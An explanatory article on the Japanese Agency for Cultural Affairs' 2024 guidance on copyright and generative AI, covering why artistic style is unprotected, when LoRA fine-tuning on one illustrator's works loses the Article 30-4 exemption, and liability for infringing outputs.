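# Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs on artistic style and AI models trained on a single creator

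## What did the agency publish, and why does it say that style is not protected?

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs (Bunkachō) administers the country's Copyright Act. In March 2024, an expert panel under the agency finished a paper on how the existing Act applies to generative AI. Two of the panel's positions matter most to illustrators. The first is that anyone may use an artist's style, because copyright protects concrete expression, not ideas. The second is that someone who further trains a finished AI model on a small set of one artist's works can lose the exemption in Article 30-4 of the Act, which normally covers AI training.

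The panel was the Legal Subcommittee of the Copyright Subdivision of the Council for Cultural Affairs (文化審議会), an advisory body. Its thirteen members were eight academics, four practising lawyers and a judge from the intellectual property division of the Tokyo District Court. They met seven times between 26 July 2023 and 29 February 2024. The result was 文化審議会's *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), in English the General Understanding on AI and Copyright, dated 15 March 2024.

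### Why the subcommittee wrote it, and what force it has

After image and text generators reached the general public, creators objected to training without permission and feared that large numbers of imitations would follow. Developers worried that they might unintentionally build an infringing model or be held responsible for what a malicious user did. People who used the tools feared infringing by accident or being attacked publicly over lawful pictures. Japan had hardly any court decisions on generative AI and copyright, and the subcommittee thought it unwise simply to wait for the courts to settle some of these questions.

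The draft drew 24,938 public comments between 23 January and 12 February 2024, only 73 of them from organisations, according to Ueno (2024), *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, sat on the subcommittee, so his is an insider's account. The statute had not changed, and SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation for software information, reports that the agency described the work as a refinement of the existing reading of the law when it presented the final text to the Copyright Subdivision on 19 March.

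The General Understanding is also not binding. The subcommittee states this on the first page and later explains that copyright law governs rights and duties between private parties. A ministry that enforces a safety rule can set the standard it will enforce, but the agency does not enforce copyright in that way. Judges decide what the Act means, case by case. The subcommittee also declined to pass final judgement on any existing AI system. It offered its own view at the time of publication, for people who need to gauge their legal risk or assert their rights.

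In the Japanese text, sentences usually end with "it is thought that" when the subcommittee as a whole took a position, and read "there was an opinion that", often in a footnote, when only some members held a view. English summaries tend to lose this distinction, so a minority view can be mistaken for the Japanese government's position.

The subcommittee promised to review the text as needed in light of infringement cases, new technology and developments abroad. 文化庁's *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス* (2024), released on 31 July, lists precautions for each kind of party. It builds on the General Understanding without replacing it.

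In May 2026, the trade site Tech Jack Solutions reported in *Japan Copyright Agency Updates AI Guidance* (2026) that the agency had issued an updated General Understanding, under which outputs designed to substitute for a particular creator's style might face closer scrutiny. The site relied on the International Bar Association's account and said it had not verified the agency's document. Official sources do not confirm the update. The government's yearly intellectual property plan, 知的財産戦略本部's *知的財産推進計画２０２６* (2026), is dated 12 June 2026, a month after the report. It cites only the March 2024 version and says related guidelines will be updated when necessary. The agency's notice of a copyright policy meeting on 9 November 2026, 文化庁's *第26期 文化審議会 著作権分科会 政策小委員会（第2回）を開催します*, listed hearings on piracy but no revision of the guidance. As of December 2026, the update is unconfirmed, and the March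 2024 text is still the one to consult.

### Ideas, expression and style

Article 2 of the Copyright Act defines a work as a creative expression of thoughts or feelings that falls within literature, scholarship, art or music. The subcommittee split this definition into four conditions and listed what each one excludes. Bare facts and data are excluded because they contain no thought or feeling, commonplace phrases because they lack creativity, and purely practical articles because they fall outside the listed fields. The expression condition excludes ideas that have not yet been expressed, however original they are. Under this condition, the subcommittee named style (*sakufū*), along with thoughts and scholarly theories, as something the Act does not protect.

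The definition does not mention "style". The statute requires expression, and the subcommittee applied that requirement to style, following the ordinary reading of the law. It gave two reasons for leaving ideas free. First, if one person could own an idea, others could no longer make works that share it, which could conflict with freedom of expression and academic freedom. Second, society gets more works and more information when ideas are open to all, which serves the Act's purpose of helping culture develop. The subcommittee added in a footnote that the WIPO Copyright Treaty, to which Japan belongs, also protects expression but not ideas.

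Suppose an illustrator is known for night scenes in thin, broken ink lines, with flat areas of teal and orange and small figures seen from behind. A second artist draws a fishing harbour in the same lines and colours, with a small figure on the quay. Anyone who knows the first illustrator's work will notice the influence. But the two artists' work shares only a style, because the harbour, the boats and their arrangement are all new.

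Now suppose the first illustrator has published a picture of a girl in a patched raincoat on the edge of a roof, her left shoe dangling, with a crooked water tower behind her and seven lanterns strung from it in a particular curve. If the second artist draws the same girl in the same pose, with the same tower and string of lanterns, he or she has taken specific choices the first illustrator made in that picture. The two pictures then share expression, and copyright can cover it even if the second artist uses watercolour and the techniques are completely different.

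Most real cases fall somewhere between a pure idea and a clear expression, and the subcommittee wrote that the line between the two has to be drawn case by case. Later in the text, it said that sharing a style is not infringement *if* style is taken to stop at the level of an idea. That condition matters because, in everyday speech, an artist's "style" can include a recurring face or a characteristic way of building a scene, and some of that may already be expression.

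The subcommittee also wanted its views on AI to be consistent with the rules for people who create without it. It treated AI as a tool and put the responsibility on the person who uses it. A painter is free to study Van Gogh and paint cypresses in heavy swirls, so it is hard to see why copyright would forbid someone with an image generator from using the same style. Illustrators pointed out that AI works faster and produces far more, but speed and volume do not change a style from an idea into an expression.

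### Why training needs an exemption at all

Although style is not protected, training a model to imitate one can still require permission, because the Act gives copyright owners control over certain acts. These include copying a work, transmitting it to the public and transferring copies. They do not include looking at a picture or remembering it, so a student who learns a style by eye needs nobody's permission. A developer who trains a model normally has to copy the picture files first, and Ueno notes that even a copy made for machine learning inside one company counts as reproduction. The files contain expression as well as style, so the developer needs either permission or an exemption.

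According to Ueno, Japan was the first country to adopt an exemption for text and data mining, in a 2009 amendment. The current Article 30-4 comes from a broader reform that the Diet passed in May 2018 and that took effect on 1 January 2019. The reformers considered a general clause like American fair use but chose several narrower provisions instead, with the most flexible wording for the uses least likely to hurt copyright owners. Article 30-4 is one of the most flexible provisions. Ueno considers it more robust than its counterparts abroad because it covers both commercial and non-commercial analysis and copyright owners cannot opt out.

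Article 30-4 allows anyone to use a work without permission, in any way and to the extent necessary, as long as the aim is neither to enjoy nor to let others enjoy "the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work", in the English wording that Ueno quotes. One of the typical cases it lists is "information analysis", which means extracting, comparing or classifying elements from a large number of works or other data. AI training normally falls under this case. A proviso at the end withdraws the exemption where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

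The difficult word is "enjoyment", in Japanese *kyōju*, which suggests receiving something fine and savouring it. The subcommittee treated a use as being for enjoyment if it aims to satisfy someone's intellectual or emotional wants through viewing, reading or hearing the work. This fits the reason behind the article. People pay for a comic because they want to read it, so a use that gives nobody that satisfaction does not normally take a paying reader away from the artist.

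The subcommittee gives the examples of an engineer who copies paintings to test a new printer and a papermaker who prints artworks to develop a paper suited to reproductions. Neither has an enjoyment purpose, even if they like the works. The aim of the copying is what matters, and it is judged by outward circumstances as well as by what the person claims to have intended.

The exemption is lost only if the enjoyment also concerns the copied work. The subcommittee said explicitly that a developer can train a model to generate pictures people will enjoy without losing the exemption. The developer would lose it by aiming to let people enjoy what the *training pictures* express.

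Article 30-4 exempts only uses without an enjoyment purpose, so a use with several purposes is not exempt if one of them is enjoyment, even if it is not the main one. For example, a studio might extract data from landscape photographs for a computer-animated film. If it only wants to know how light falls on hills, Article 30-4 applies. If it also wants film scenes in which viewers can still recognise what made those photographs distinctive, it has an enjoyment purpose too and needs another legal basis.

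According to Ueno, some scholars, including Yasuyuki Echi and Makiko Takabe, disagree. They argue that because the statute lists information analysis as an example of non-enjoyment use, anyone who copies works for information analysis is exempt by definition, even if they also have other purposes. The statute's wording gives this argument some support. Ueno nevertheless finds the subcommittee's reading understandable, because the same reform also produced Article 47-5, which covers people who analyse works and then show small parts of them along with the results. Article 47-5 has tighter limits, which would have little effect if Article 30-4 already covered analysis aimed at reproducing the works. The argument from Article 47-5 seems the better one, though no court has ruled on it yet.

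### How a few pictures can steer a model

Everything so far applies to AI training in general, but the dispute over style is mostly about additional training, or fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, someone takes a model that a developer has already trained on a huge collection and trains it a little more on a small one. The subcommittee singled this out as a new technique that matters for copyright because it can produce outputs strongly influenced by the small collection. It gave LoRA (low-rank adaptation) as its example.

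An image model is, in substance, a very large store of numbers in rectangular tables, or matrices. As the model turns a prompt into a picture, it multiplies intermediate results by these matrices again and again. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the numbers themselves, which takes a lot of memory and leaves the user with a full-sized copy of the model. With LoRA one leaves the original matrix *W* frozen and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*:

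*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 1024 rows and 1024 columns, or 1,048,576 numbers. At rank 8, *B* is 1024 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1024. Each holds 8,192 numbers, so training has to find 16,384 in all, about 1.6 per cent as many as in *W*. Their product is a 1024 by 1024 matrix, so it can change every entry of *W*, but the rank limits how many independent patterns those changes can combine. A real model has many such matrices, so a complete LoRA is larger, but it is still small enough for a hobbyist to train on a home computer and share as a separate file.

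Twenty or thirty pictures can have a large effect on a model that has already seen millions, because the frozen numbers already cover how hands, rain and rooftops look. The correction only has to shift the results in one direction. The pictures also share a style. In the original training, images by countless artists changed the numbers in different directions, and no single artist's habits had much influence. In a set by one illustrator, every picture shifts the correction towards the same line and palette, and the training program runs through the set many times. The correction then affects every picture that a user generates with the LoRA switched on.

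The law has trouble with this kind of training because *B* and *A* don't store style separately from whatever else the pictures have in common. They can pick up the broken ink line and the teal shadows, but also the girl's face and her patched raincoat if she appears in most of the pictures. A model that reproduces the girl may therefore come from someone who wanted only the style, or from someone who wanted the girl and can claim to have wanted only the style. Article 30-4 distinguishes between these two people by their purpose.

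## When does training on one creator's works count as an enjoyment purpose?

On pages 19 to 21 of the General Understanding, the subcommittee bases the answer on what someone wants the model to produce when they copy pictures for additional training, including when they collect and prepare the pictures. Someone who wants output that contains the creative expression of the training pictures has an enjoyment purpose and loses the Article 30-4 exemption. Someone who wants only the style keeps the exemption, unless the proviso applies.

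### What the trainer wants the model to produce

A person who further trains a model to output all or part of the creative expression in the training works clearly has an enjoyment purpose. The subcommittee's example is a developer or service provider who deliberately overfits a model, training it so heavily on its examples that it reproduces them instead of learning what they have in common. Engineers normally treat overfitting as a fault, so anyone who seeks it probably wants the pictures themselves. The purpose also exists when a trainer wants only part of a picture's expression, such as the girl but not the roof behind her.

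The case is harder when someone does not intend to output that expression but trains on a small amount of data so that it strongly influences the results. The subcommittee would ask whether the purpose was to produce output in which people can directly perceive the creative expression of the training works. It took "directly perceive" from the courts' test for whether one work is similar enough to another to infringe. The Article 30-4 exemption does not apply if that was the purpose, but otherwise it does, however strong the influence.

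The passage seems contradictory because it starts with someone who does not intend to output the expression, then leaves open whether that was their purpose after all. The subcommittee most likely meant purpose as a court would assess it from the facts. On that reading, a trainer can have an enjoyment purpose that they deny or never thought through.

The subcommittee then considered training on a small set of one creator's works so that anyone can imitate the style, a practice that worried illustrators. It pointed out that one creator's works may share creative expression as well as style, and that someone who trains a model to output this shared expression has an enjoyment purpose. Wanting only what the works have in common, rather than any particular picture, therefore doesn't by itself rule out an enjoyment purpose, because the common elements may be protected.

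Training on a single creator's works is not unlawful in itself. Works by one illustrator are more likely to share expression than works by fifty, but the test still depends on what the trainer intends. The subcommittee applied the same test to small training sets taken from pirate sites, so using a pirated source does not in itself prove an enjoyment purpose.

It also doesn't matter if the trainer hopes to enjoy the results, such as new harbour scenes in a favourite illustrator's style. Footnote 21 bases this on the words "that work" in Article 30-4, which refer to the work being copied. The intellectual property scholar Yoshiyuki Tamura (2025), in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題*, makes the practical argument that people build most generative models to produce something others will enjoy, so hardly any models would qualify for the exemption if that purpose ruled them out.

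### How to prove a purpose

Few people announce that they want to copy, so the circumstances of the training count as well as the trainer's own account. For a LoRA, these might include the captions on the training images, the number of passes through the training set, and the sample images the trainer used to advertise the file.

The relevant purpose is the one the trainer had when copying the pictures. Later outputs cannot change that purpose, but they can be evidence of it. The subcommittee described using outputs this way as ordinary fact-finding.

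A few outputs that share creative expression with the training works are normally not enough to infer an enjoyment purpose. If such outputs occur "remarkably frequently" (Ueno's English translation), that is one factor in favour of inferring it. The subcommittee gave no percentage and did not explain what to count, which could make a large difference. For example, a LoRA trained on forty pictures might reproduce one of them in half of its outputs, or each of the forty in one output per thousand.

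The prompts also matter. In footnote 24, the subcommittee wrote that frequent similar outputs do not count against the business that did the training when users intentionally caused them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 outputs show the girl in the patched raincoat. This is good evidence about what the trainer built if the users asked only for a fishing harbour, but it is evidence about the users if they uploaded the original picture and asked for something close to it.

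Frequency probably means more for a LoRA than for a large general model, because a LoRA has much more room for each picture. Tamura cites an estimate that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, has about 4 gigabytes of numbers for some 2 billion training pictures, or roughly 2 bytes each. He notes that this average can mislead because the model learns from many pictures jointly. Still, a 40-megabyte LoRA file trained on 40 pictures has a megabyte for each. That does not prove that the file has retained the pictures, but lack of space is not a reason to think it hasn't.

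Some members of the subcommittee also think that a court has reason to infer that a business had no enjoyment purpose if the business takes effective technical measures against infringing outputs. Elsewhere, the subcommittee mentions services that refuse prompts naming living artists. A company that runs its own image generator can do this, but a hobbyist who uploads a LoRA file cannot, because other people run the file on their own computers. The hobbyist can test the model before release and discard versions that reproduce the training pictures, but the members do not address precautions of that kind.

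### Three models from the same forty pictures

Suppose the illustrator has now published 40 pictures of the girl in the patched raincoat. The places and poses differ, but her face and costume design are the same in all 40. Three people, Aoki, Baba and Chiba, each train a LoRA on the full set.

Aoki gives each picture its own code word and trains the model until the word alone produces a close copy. She is deliberately overfitting the model to reproduce the pictures, so she has an enjoyment purpose. This would be in doubt only if she were an engineer studying how models memorise. The engineer with the printer has no enjoyment purpose, even though the printer outputs the whole painting. By the same logic, a laboratory could perhaps overfit a model purely as an experiment without having an enjoyment purpose, but the subcommittee did not discuss this.

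Baba wants the model to learn only the illustrator's broken ink line and flat teal and orange. He describes the girl and her coat in the captions so that the model can connect them with ordinary words rather than with the style. He tests the model by asking for kitchens and harbours, and discards versions that add the girl when he hasn't asked for her. If the line and colour are only style here, Baba has no enjoyment purpose, even if everyone who sees his results thinks of the illustrator.

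The test gives Baba no clear answer on two questions. The first is when a use of line and colour becomes specific enough to be expression, which the subcommittee left to be decided case by case. The second is what happens if the girl keeps appearing despite his efforts, which is quite possible when she is in every training picture. Her frequent appearance would count against him and his captions would count for him, but the subcommittee did not say how to balance them. His position would get worse if he noticed the problem, copied the set again and trained in the same way. Because his purpose at the time of copying matters, a court could consider what he had learned from the first attempt.

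Chiba wants to draw the girl on trains and in supermarkets, where the illustrator never drew her, and has no interest in reproducing any of the 40 pictures. The subcommittee's point about shared expression fits this case best. If the girl's face and patched coat together amount to creative expression, and viewers could directly perceive that expression in the new pictures, then Chiba has an enjoyment purpose.

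The fact that no single picture survives in the file would not help her. Tamura explains that a model may reduce each picture to numbers too coarse to recreate it, but that many pictures of one character can together leave enough information to recreate the character. He does not regard the result as independent creation.

But if the girl's design were plain, with a round face, large eyes and an ordinary school uniform, Chiba might be taking nothing that copyright protects. Most characters are somewhere between these two cases, and the subcommittee named no features that settle the matter. For a model like Chiba's, I think the main dispute would be about the drawing, since her intentions are obvious.

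### How the wording changed

The test began with the agency's example of the film studio and its landscape photographs, on a 2023 slide about AI and copyright. The agency already referred to the "essential expressive features" of the originals, which is close to the final test, but it had not yet applied the idea to additional training.

By late 2023 the subcommittee was discussing fine-tuning directly. An outline and a set of slides (dated 11 December) for its discussions contained questions about two kinds of fine-tuning. The first was fine-tuning meant to output the training data "as is". The second was fine-tuning on a small amount of data without that intention, which makes the data strongly influence the output. Neither document had a passage on works by a single creator.

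The final text answers both questions and replaces "as is" with "all or part of the creative expression". The new wording is stricter in one way, because a trainer who wants a slightly altered copy, or only one figure from a picture, can no longer argue that the output differs from the data. It also protects people who imitate style, because the test is now whether people can directly perceive creative expression. The outline had referred to the influence of training data, which could include line and palette. The passage on one creator's works covers training sets in which style and expression overlap.

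The rule on frequent similar outputs changed too. The outline only raised the question of whether Article 30-4 could still apply when a model produces something similar to a training work. The draft of 20 December 2023 treated frequent similar outputs as evidence of an enjoyment purpose. Ueno objected on 2 January 2024 that businesses might conclude they had to prevent such outputs or lose the exemption. The subcommittee responded by adding the word "remarkably". Ueno takes the final version to mean that frequent similar outputs do not establish an enjoyment purpose by themselves.

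### What scholars say about the test

Ueno writes that how to determine whether an enjoyment purpose exists "remains an issue". Tamura is more critical, though he too sides with the subcommittee against Echi on mixed purposes. He replies to Echi's argument from the statute's list of examples that being on such a list is not always enough. When a Japanese law refers to "A and other things specified by cabinet order", the order has to specify A as well.

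Tamura mainly objects to treating frequent similar outputs as evidence of an enjoyment purpose. A developer who gathers pictures from the internet will collect many of Luffy, the hero of the manga *One Piece*, with his name beside them. Users who type the name may then often get something close to Luffy, and the same will happen with many other characters. Tamura cannot see where "frequently" becomes "remarkably frequently", and he fears that this uncertainty will discourage developers from large-scale training.

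Tamura would find an enjoyment purpose only if the trainer did something that general-purpose training does not need. His examples include specialised additional training meant to reproduce creative expression, and overfitting that reduces the model's ability to generalise. This would give developers of large models a clearer rule, but it would be less helpful to someone training a LoRA on one illustrator's pictures, who has already gone beyond what general-purpose training needs. Tamura holds that aiming at style alone is not an enjoyment purpose, so Baba would keep the exemption under his approach. Chiba's case would still depend on whether the girl is expression.

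Other scholars propose different tests. Tamura reports that Koji Okumura would deny the exemption when the aim is for the model to store the expression of the training works and output at least part of it. Tamura worries that this could leave very little of Article 30-4, because general models retain the expression of popular characters anyway. Toshiya Kaneko would instead apply the proviso based on how likely similar outputs are and whether the developer has a suitable way to prevent them. Tamura finds that threshold unclear too, and would apply the proviso only to developers who fail to adopt a preventive measure available at reasonable cost.

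Some of the disagreement may be about what "style" (*gafū*) means. Hisao Shiomi wrote in 2019 that a person who aims to reproduce a style does have an enjoyment purpose, which seems to contradict the subcommittee's view. Tamura thinks Shiomi probably meant cases where the similarity extends to expression. He warns that people use *gafū* for very different degrees of similarity, so they can seem to disagree when they would decide the same case the same way.

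A public comment hosted by Meiji University, dated 12 February 2024, objected that the draft went too far into contested or purely hypothetical cases that courts should decide on real facts. Its example was the sale of databases for AI training, not the enjoyment test. The objection is weaker for single-creator training, because people were already doing it, but the comment is right that a court looking at actual pictures could say much more about Baba and Chiba than a committee could.

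### Training at home

A trainer who can't rely on Article 30-4 can still rely on permission or another exception. Article 47-5 is unlikely to help with image generation, because it covers only uses that are incidental to providing the results of an analysis. The subcommittee thought that the use is not incidental when a generated image contains the creative expression of an existing picture, and that the trainer then generally needs permission.

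The private-use exception in Article 30 is much more useful. It lets people copy works for use by themselves, their family or a similarly small circle. The subcommittee confirmed that this includes copying pictures to train an AI model for such use, whether or not Article 30-4 applies. Aoki may therefore copy all 40 pictures at home, for her own use, even though she wants the model to reproduce them. A studio that trains a LoRA for a commercial production could not do the same, because it is not a small private circle.

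Article 30 covers only copying, so it does not allow Aoki to give a training set to others or put it online for them. Article 30-4 allows a person without an enjoyment purpose to do both. If Aoki posts the 40 pictures as a ready-made dataset, she needs permission or a different exception.

The subcommittee's warning was about the dataset. Whether a LoRA file also contains a copy of the pictures depends on what it retained from training. Uploading the file goes beyond private use of the model either way. The agency's Checklist and Guidance tells private individuals who make, publish and use a LoRA to follow its advice for developers, service providers and users.

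## When does a picture in a creator's style infringe, and who is liable?

A court would judge a generated picture separately from the training behind it. Baba could train his LoRA lawfully and still infringe if the girl in the patched raincoat appears in a picture he posts. A harbour scene Chiba makes with her LoRA can be lawful even if she infringed by training it. For generated pictures, the subcommittee applied the rules courts already use for drawings made by hand. A picture infringes if it is similar to an earlier work, its maker relied on that work, and no exemption applies.

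The private-use exception covers generating the picture of the girl at home, just as it covers training the model there, but it doesn't cover posting the picture on social media, as the agency points out in the Checklist and Guidance.

### Similarity

The leading decision is the Supreme Court's Esashi Oiwake judgment of 2001. The writer of a book about Esashi, a Hokkaido town known for a folk song, sued the broadcaster NHK over a programme's narration. Both texts described how the town, once rich from herring, now comes alive once a year for a folk-song contest. The lower courts found infringement, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the texts shared only facts, ideas and ordinary wording. A later work is similar if people can directly perceive the earlier work's essential expressive features in it.

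Suppose two people generate pictures with LoRAs trained on the illustrator's 40 pictures. The first picture shows an empty tram depot in the rain, drawn in thin broken lines and flat teal and orange, with the same lonely mood. The second shows the girl choosing oranges in a supermarket, in bright watercolour. The supermarket picture is the one that may infringe, although the depot would probably make fans think of the illustrator sooner.

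Similarity depends on what each picture shares with the originals once ideas and commonplace features are excluded. For the depot, the shared features are line, palette and mood, and if these are only style, nothing is left. For the supermarket, "a girl in a raincoat" is excluded as an idea and large eyes as commonplace, but her particular face, the arrangement of the patches and the way they combine may remain. If viewers can directly perceive that combination in the new pictures, the pictures are similar to the originals, even though the pose, setting and technique are new.

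The illustrator would have to base the claim on actual drawings. In a 1997 case about Popeye neckties, the Supreme Court held that a character in the abstract is not a work, so copyright protects the drawings of it. But a copy doesn't have to match a particular panel, so the illustrator needn't have drawn the girl in a supermarket.

A footnote in the General Understanding records an opinion that, now that AI has made creation easy, courts should consider technical progress when they decide how far the "essential features" extend. It leaves open whether that should widen or narrow protection.

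### Reliance

Similarity alone does not establish infringement, because two people can draw the same thing independently. The Supreme Court established this in 1978 in a dispute over the song *One Rainy Night in Tokyo*. It held that someone who didn't know an earlier song because they had no chance to encounter it had not copied it, even if their ignorance was due to carelessness.

Courts usually infer reliance from a person's opportunity to see the earlier work and from how close the two works are. AI complicates this because a user may never have seen a picture that the developer used in training. The subcommittee therefore distinguished three situations:

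| Did the user know the work? | Did the training data include it? | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes |
| No | Yes | Normally presumed |
| No | No | No, the resemblance is a coincidence |

Uploading a picture, or typing its title, is good evidence that the user knew it. In September 2026, the publisher Shogakukan apologised for copyright infringement on its website Serai.jp, according to *肖像画をChatGPTに読み込ませて出力→加工して納品 委託先による著作権侵害で、小学館「サライ.jp」が謝罪* (梅林, 2026). A freelance illustrator had uploaded a portrait of the noblewoman Gōhime, on display at Okayama Castle, to ChatGPT without permission, then retouched the output and delivered it. The publisher's admission is not a court ruling, but reliance would be hard to deny on those facts.

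A user who didn't know the work can still rebut the presumption by showing that technical safeguards keep the model from outputting the expression in its training data. An output filter might be enough. One opinion in the subcommittee was that a filter shows only that the user wasn't negligent and cannot undo reliance, because the model has already learned from the work.

With a model trained on one creator, reliance is usually easy to show. The trainer chose the pictures and therefore knew them. Other users often know whose work it is, because people tend to search for such models by the artist's name. Even someone who downloads the model as "teal night style" and has never heard of the illustrator is presumed to have relied on the pictures, since they were in the training data. A filter does little to rebut that presumption if users can switch it off.

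An illustrator can establish reliance without proving what was in the training set. The agency advises creators in the Checklist and Guidance that they can do so through the user's knowledge of the work, access to it or a high degree of similarity. If the training data matters, a court can order a developer to produce records.

Disputes over single-creator models should therefore depend on similarity. Baba can admit that he relied on all 40 pictures to make the tram depot picture without hurting his case, if he took only their style.

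### The Ghibli-style images of 2025

In spring 2025, after OpenAI updated ChatGPT's image generator, users filled social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the animation studio behind *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. On 16 April, the opposition politician Masato Imai asked in the Cabinet Committee of Japan's House of Representatives whether the pictures were legal. Hirohiko Nakahara, a director-general at the education ministry, which the agency is part of, answered for the government.

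Nakahara replied that the courts would ultimately decide, according to SoraNews24's *Can the Japanese government make AI-generated Ghibli images illegal?* (2025), which drew on the newspaper Sankei Shimbun. He said similarity in style or ideas alone would not infringe, but in the English account he added that AI content "similar to or reliant on" existing works might. The case law requires both similarity and reliance, so the "or" is probably a translation error.

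Imai said that a picture would be illegal if it were recognised as "Ghibli itself". SoraNews24 thought this would be hard to establish, because the studio has used 15 character designers and its look combines the work of many artists. That mix of artists is a good reason to treat the general Ghibli look as a style, but it matters less in a lawsuit. The copyright owner could compare the generated picture with a single drawing of Totoro, without having to define "Ghibli itself".

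The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT 'Ghibli Craze' Sparks Japan's Response* drew a similar line, at pictures of people standing beside Totoro or scenes from *Spirited Away*. The words "AI Does Not Infringe Copyright" in its headline went too far. If a father uploads his own holiday photograph and asks for a Ghibli look, the people and the composition come from the photograph, and the result may share only style with the films. If he asks for Totoro to stand next to his daughter and posts the result, he may well infringe.

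### Who answers for an infringing picture

The user is normally liable for an infringing picture, because the user made it. But Japanese courts can also treat someone else as the person who legally did the copying. In 2011, the Supreme Court considered a company that kept television recorders for customers to operate remotely. Although the customers chose the programmes, the Court held that the company copied them if it managed the recorders and fed the broadcasts into the machines.

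The subcommittee applied this approach to developers and providers of AI. They are more likely to be liable if the model often produces infringing pictures, or if they know it probably will and do nothing to prevent it, and less likely if they take preventive measures. If a model doesn't often produce infringing pictures and a user deliberately makes it do so, responsibility tends to stay with the user. Another opinion was that a business that isn't liable as the copier could still be liable for helping the user infringe.

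These factors would count heavily against Chiba if she published her LoRA. She built it to draw the girl, so she knows what it will produce, and a measure that prevented that output would defeat her purpose. Being a hobbyist probably wouldn't help her, because the subcommittee wrote that developers and providers are mainly, but not only, businesses.

呉楠 (2025) starts from a Chinese case about generated pictures of the superhero Ultraman and argues in *生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察* that Japanese law, too, should hold AI service providers liable when they neglect their duty of care.

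### Training on pirated copies

People who collect pictures online often can't tell which ones are pirated, and the subcommittee accepted that some pirated copies will end up in training data. But it said businesses must refrain from knowingly collecting from pirate sites. A business that does this is more likely to be liable for infringing pictures that users later make with its model.

The risk is highest when the business wants the pictures for training on a small dataset that will strongly influence the output. For example, a company might take all of the illustrator's comics from a known pirate site and train a LoRA on them. The subcommittee thought that if the company knows the model will probably produce infringing pictures and could prevent this but doesn't, it has breached a duty of care and is more likely to be liable for them.

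Footnotes record two further opinions that the subcommittee as a whole did not adopt. One was that a business is also more likely to be liable if it takes no technical measures after a copyright owner has told it that a copy is pirated. The other was that knowing a copy is pirated, or failing to notice when one should have, makes it more likely that the proviso removes the Article 30-4 exemption.

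### What the illustrator can demand

The illustrator can ask a court for an injunction to stop a user from generating more infringing pictures or publishing existing ones, and to order their disposal, whatever the user knew. Damages require intent or negligence, and criminal penalties require intent. A user who innocently generated a copy may still have to pay the equivalent of a reasonable licence fee, because people can't legally keep an unjustified gain.

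Prosecutors also generally need a complaint from the victim, except in cases such as exact pirated copies, according to the Checklist and Guidance. The agency offers free consultations with lawyers for creators considering action.

If a developer or provider is liable, the illustrator can demand measures that prevent further infringement, such as blocking certain prompts. A court can also order a developer to remove the illustrator's pictures from a dataset if the developer is likely to use it for infringing training again, but this would not change the existing model.

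It is harder to get a court to order a model's destruction. Article 112 of the Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of things that constitute an infringement, things produced by an infringement, and equipment used only to infringe. The subcommittee thought a trained model usually fits none of these descriptions, because it is not normally a copy of its training pictures and can generate many pictures that don't resemble them.

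If a model is highly likely to produce pictures similar to its training works, their creative expression may remain in the model. The model would then legally be a copy, and a court could order its destruction. In footnote 37, the subcommittee expected that if someone trained a model with an enjoyment purpose, courts could order its destruction in many cases. Aoki's overfitted LoRA is the obvious candidate for such an order. But if an exemption covers the copying, there is no infringement and no ground for destruction, so Aoki is safer while she keeps both the file and its pictures at home.

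An illustrator might prefer an order to remove only one picture's influence from the model. The subcommittee thought courts would normally refuse this, partly because retraining could cost as much as the original training. This objection is serious for a large general model but weak for a LoRA that someone can retrain on a home computer. The greater difficulty with a LoRA is that other people may already have downloaded it, and an order against the uploader doesn't remove their copies.

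### What the agency asks of someone who publishes a LoRA

If Baba publishes his LoRA and keeps using it, the Checklist and Guidance has advice for him as a developer, provider and user. The agency says that skipping an item doesn't automatically create liability and that following every item doesn't guarantee safety.

As a developer, Baba should first check that he has no enjoyment purpose. He should also avoid known pirate sites, respect passwords and other technical barriers to AI data collection, and not train the model to reproduce the pictures as they are. The agency asks him to keep records of where the pictures came from and why he trained the model as he did. He may need them because whoever relies on an exemption normally has to prove that its conditions are met. If Baba has lost his captions and test results, he may struggle to show that he wanted only the style. In Chiba's case,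 good records would mostly help the illustrator.

As a provider, he should tell people, as far as possible, what he trained the model on and which uses could infringe. His terms of use might forbid users from entering existing works or their titles. He should also decide in advance how to respond if someone uses the file to infringe, which could include taking it down and finding out what went wrong.

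When he uses the LoRA himself, Baba should not try to generate anything similar to an existing work. The agency suggests an image search before he publishes a picture, and wants him to keep his prompts in case he has to explain how he made it. The search is a sensible check against exact copies, but Baba can recognize the girl's face better than a search engine can.

### Cases so far

By December 2026, no Japanese judgment, lawsuit or prosecution over training an AI model on a single creator's works, or over such a model's outputs, was publicly known. One may exist, because settlements and police referrals aren't always reported.

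The closest Japanese lawsuit is about the alleged copying of AI-generated pictures rather than a creator's style. Sai, an Osaka company, uses ChatGPT and other tools to make pictures of hair models, which about 4,000 salons use. It is suing a salon in Chiba Prefecture for 26 million yen, as KTV's *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI “AI著作物”で前例なき裁判 文学賞も席巻 突きつけられた深刻な問い* reported in September 2026. Sai says the salon reworked its pictures with AI and posted them without permission. The salon replies that its own AI pictures happened to look similar and that Sai's pictures have no copyright anyway.

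Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japanese AI-image copyright fight could bring first court test of human creativity*, describes what appears to be the same dispute, which is before courts in Tokyo and Osaka. A ruling could settle how much human involvement an AI picture needs before copyright protects it. It might also clarify reliance, since the salon says the resemblance is a coincidence. But nobody in the case is accused of training a model on one artist's work.

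A Chinese case is much closer to Chiba's. In *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the Shanghai Jinshan District People's Court held in November 2025 that a user named Li had infringed copyright by training, publishing and using a LoRA of the character Medusa for commercial purposes. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reports that a Shanghai court upheld the finding against the user and cleared the platform, in what seems to be an appeal of the same case. Chinese rulings do not bind Japanese judges, who would have to deal with Article 30-4 first. Still, the court found that Li had copied the character's original expression, and the illustrator would have to prove the same kind of copying against Chiba.

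## What did illustrators argue, and what answer did they get?

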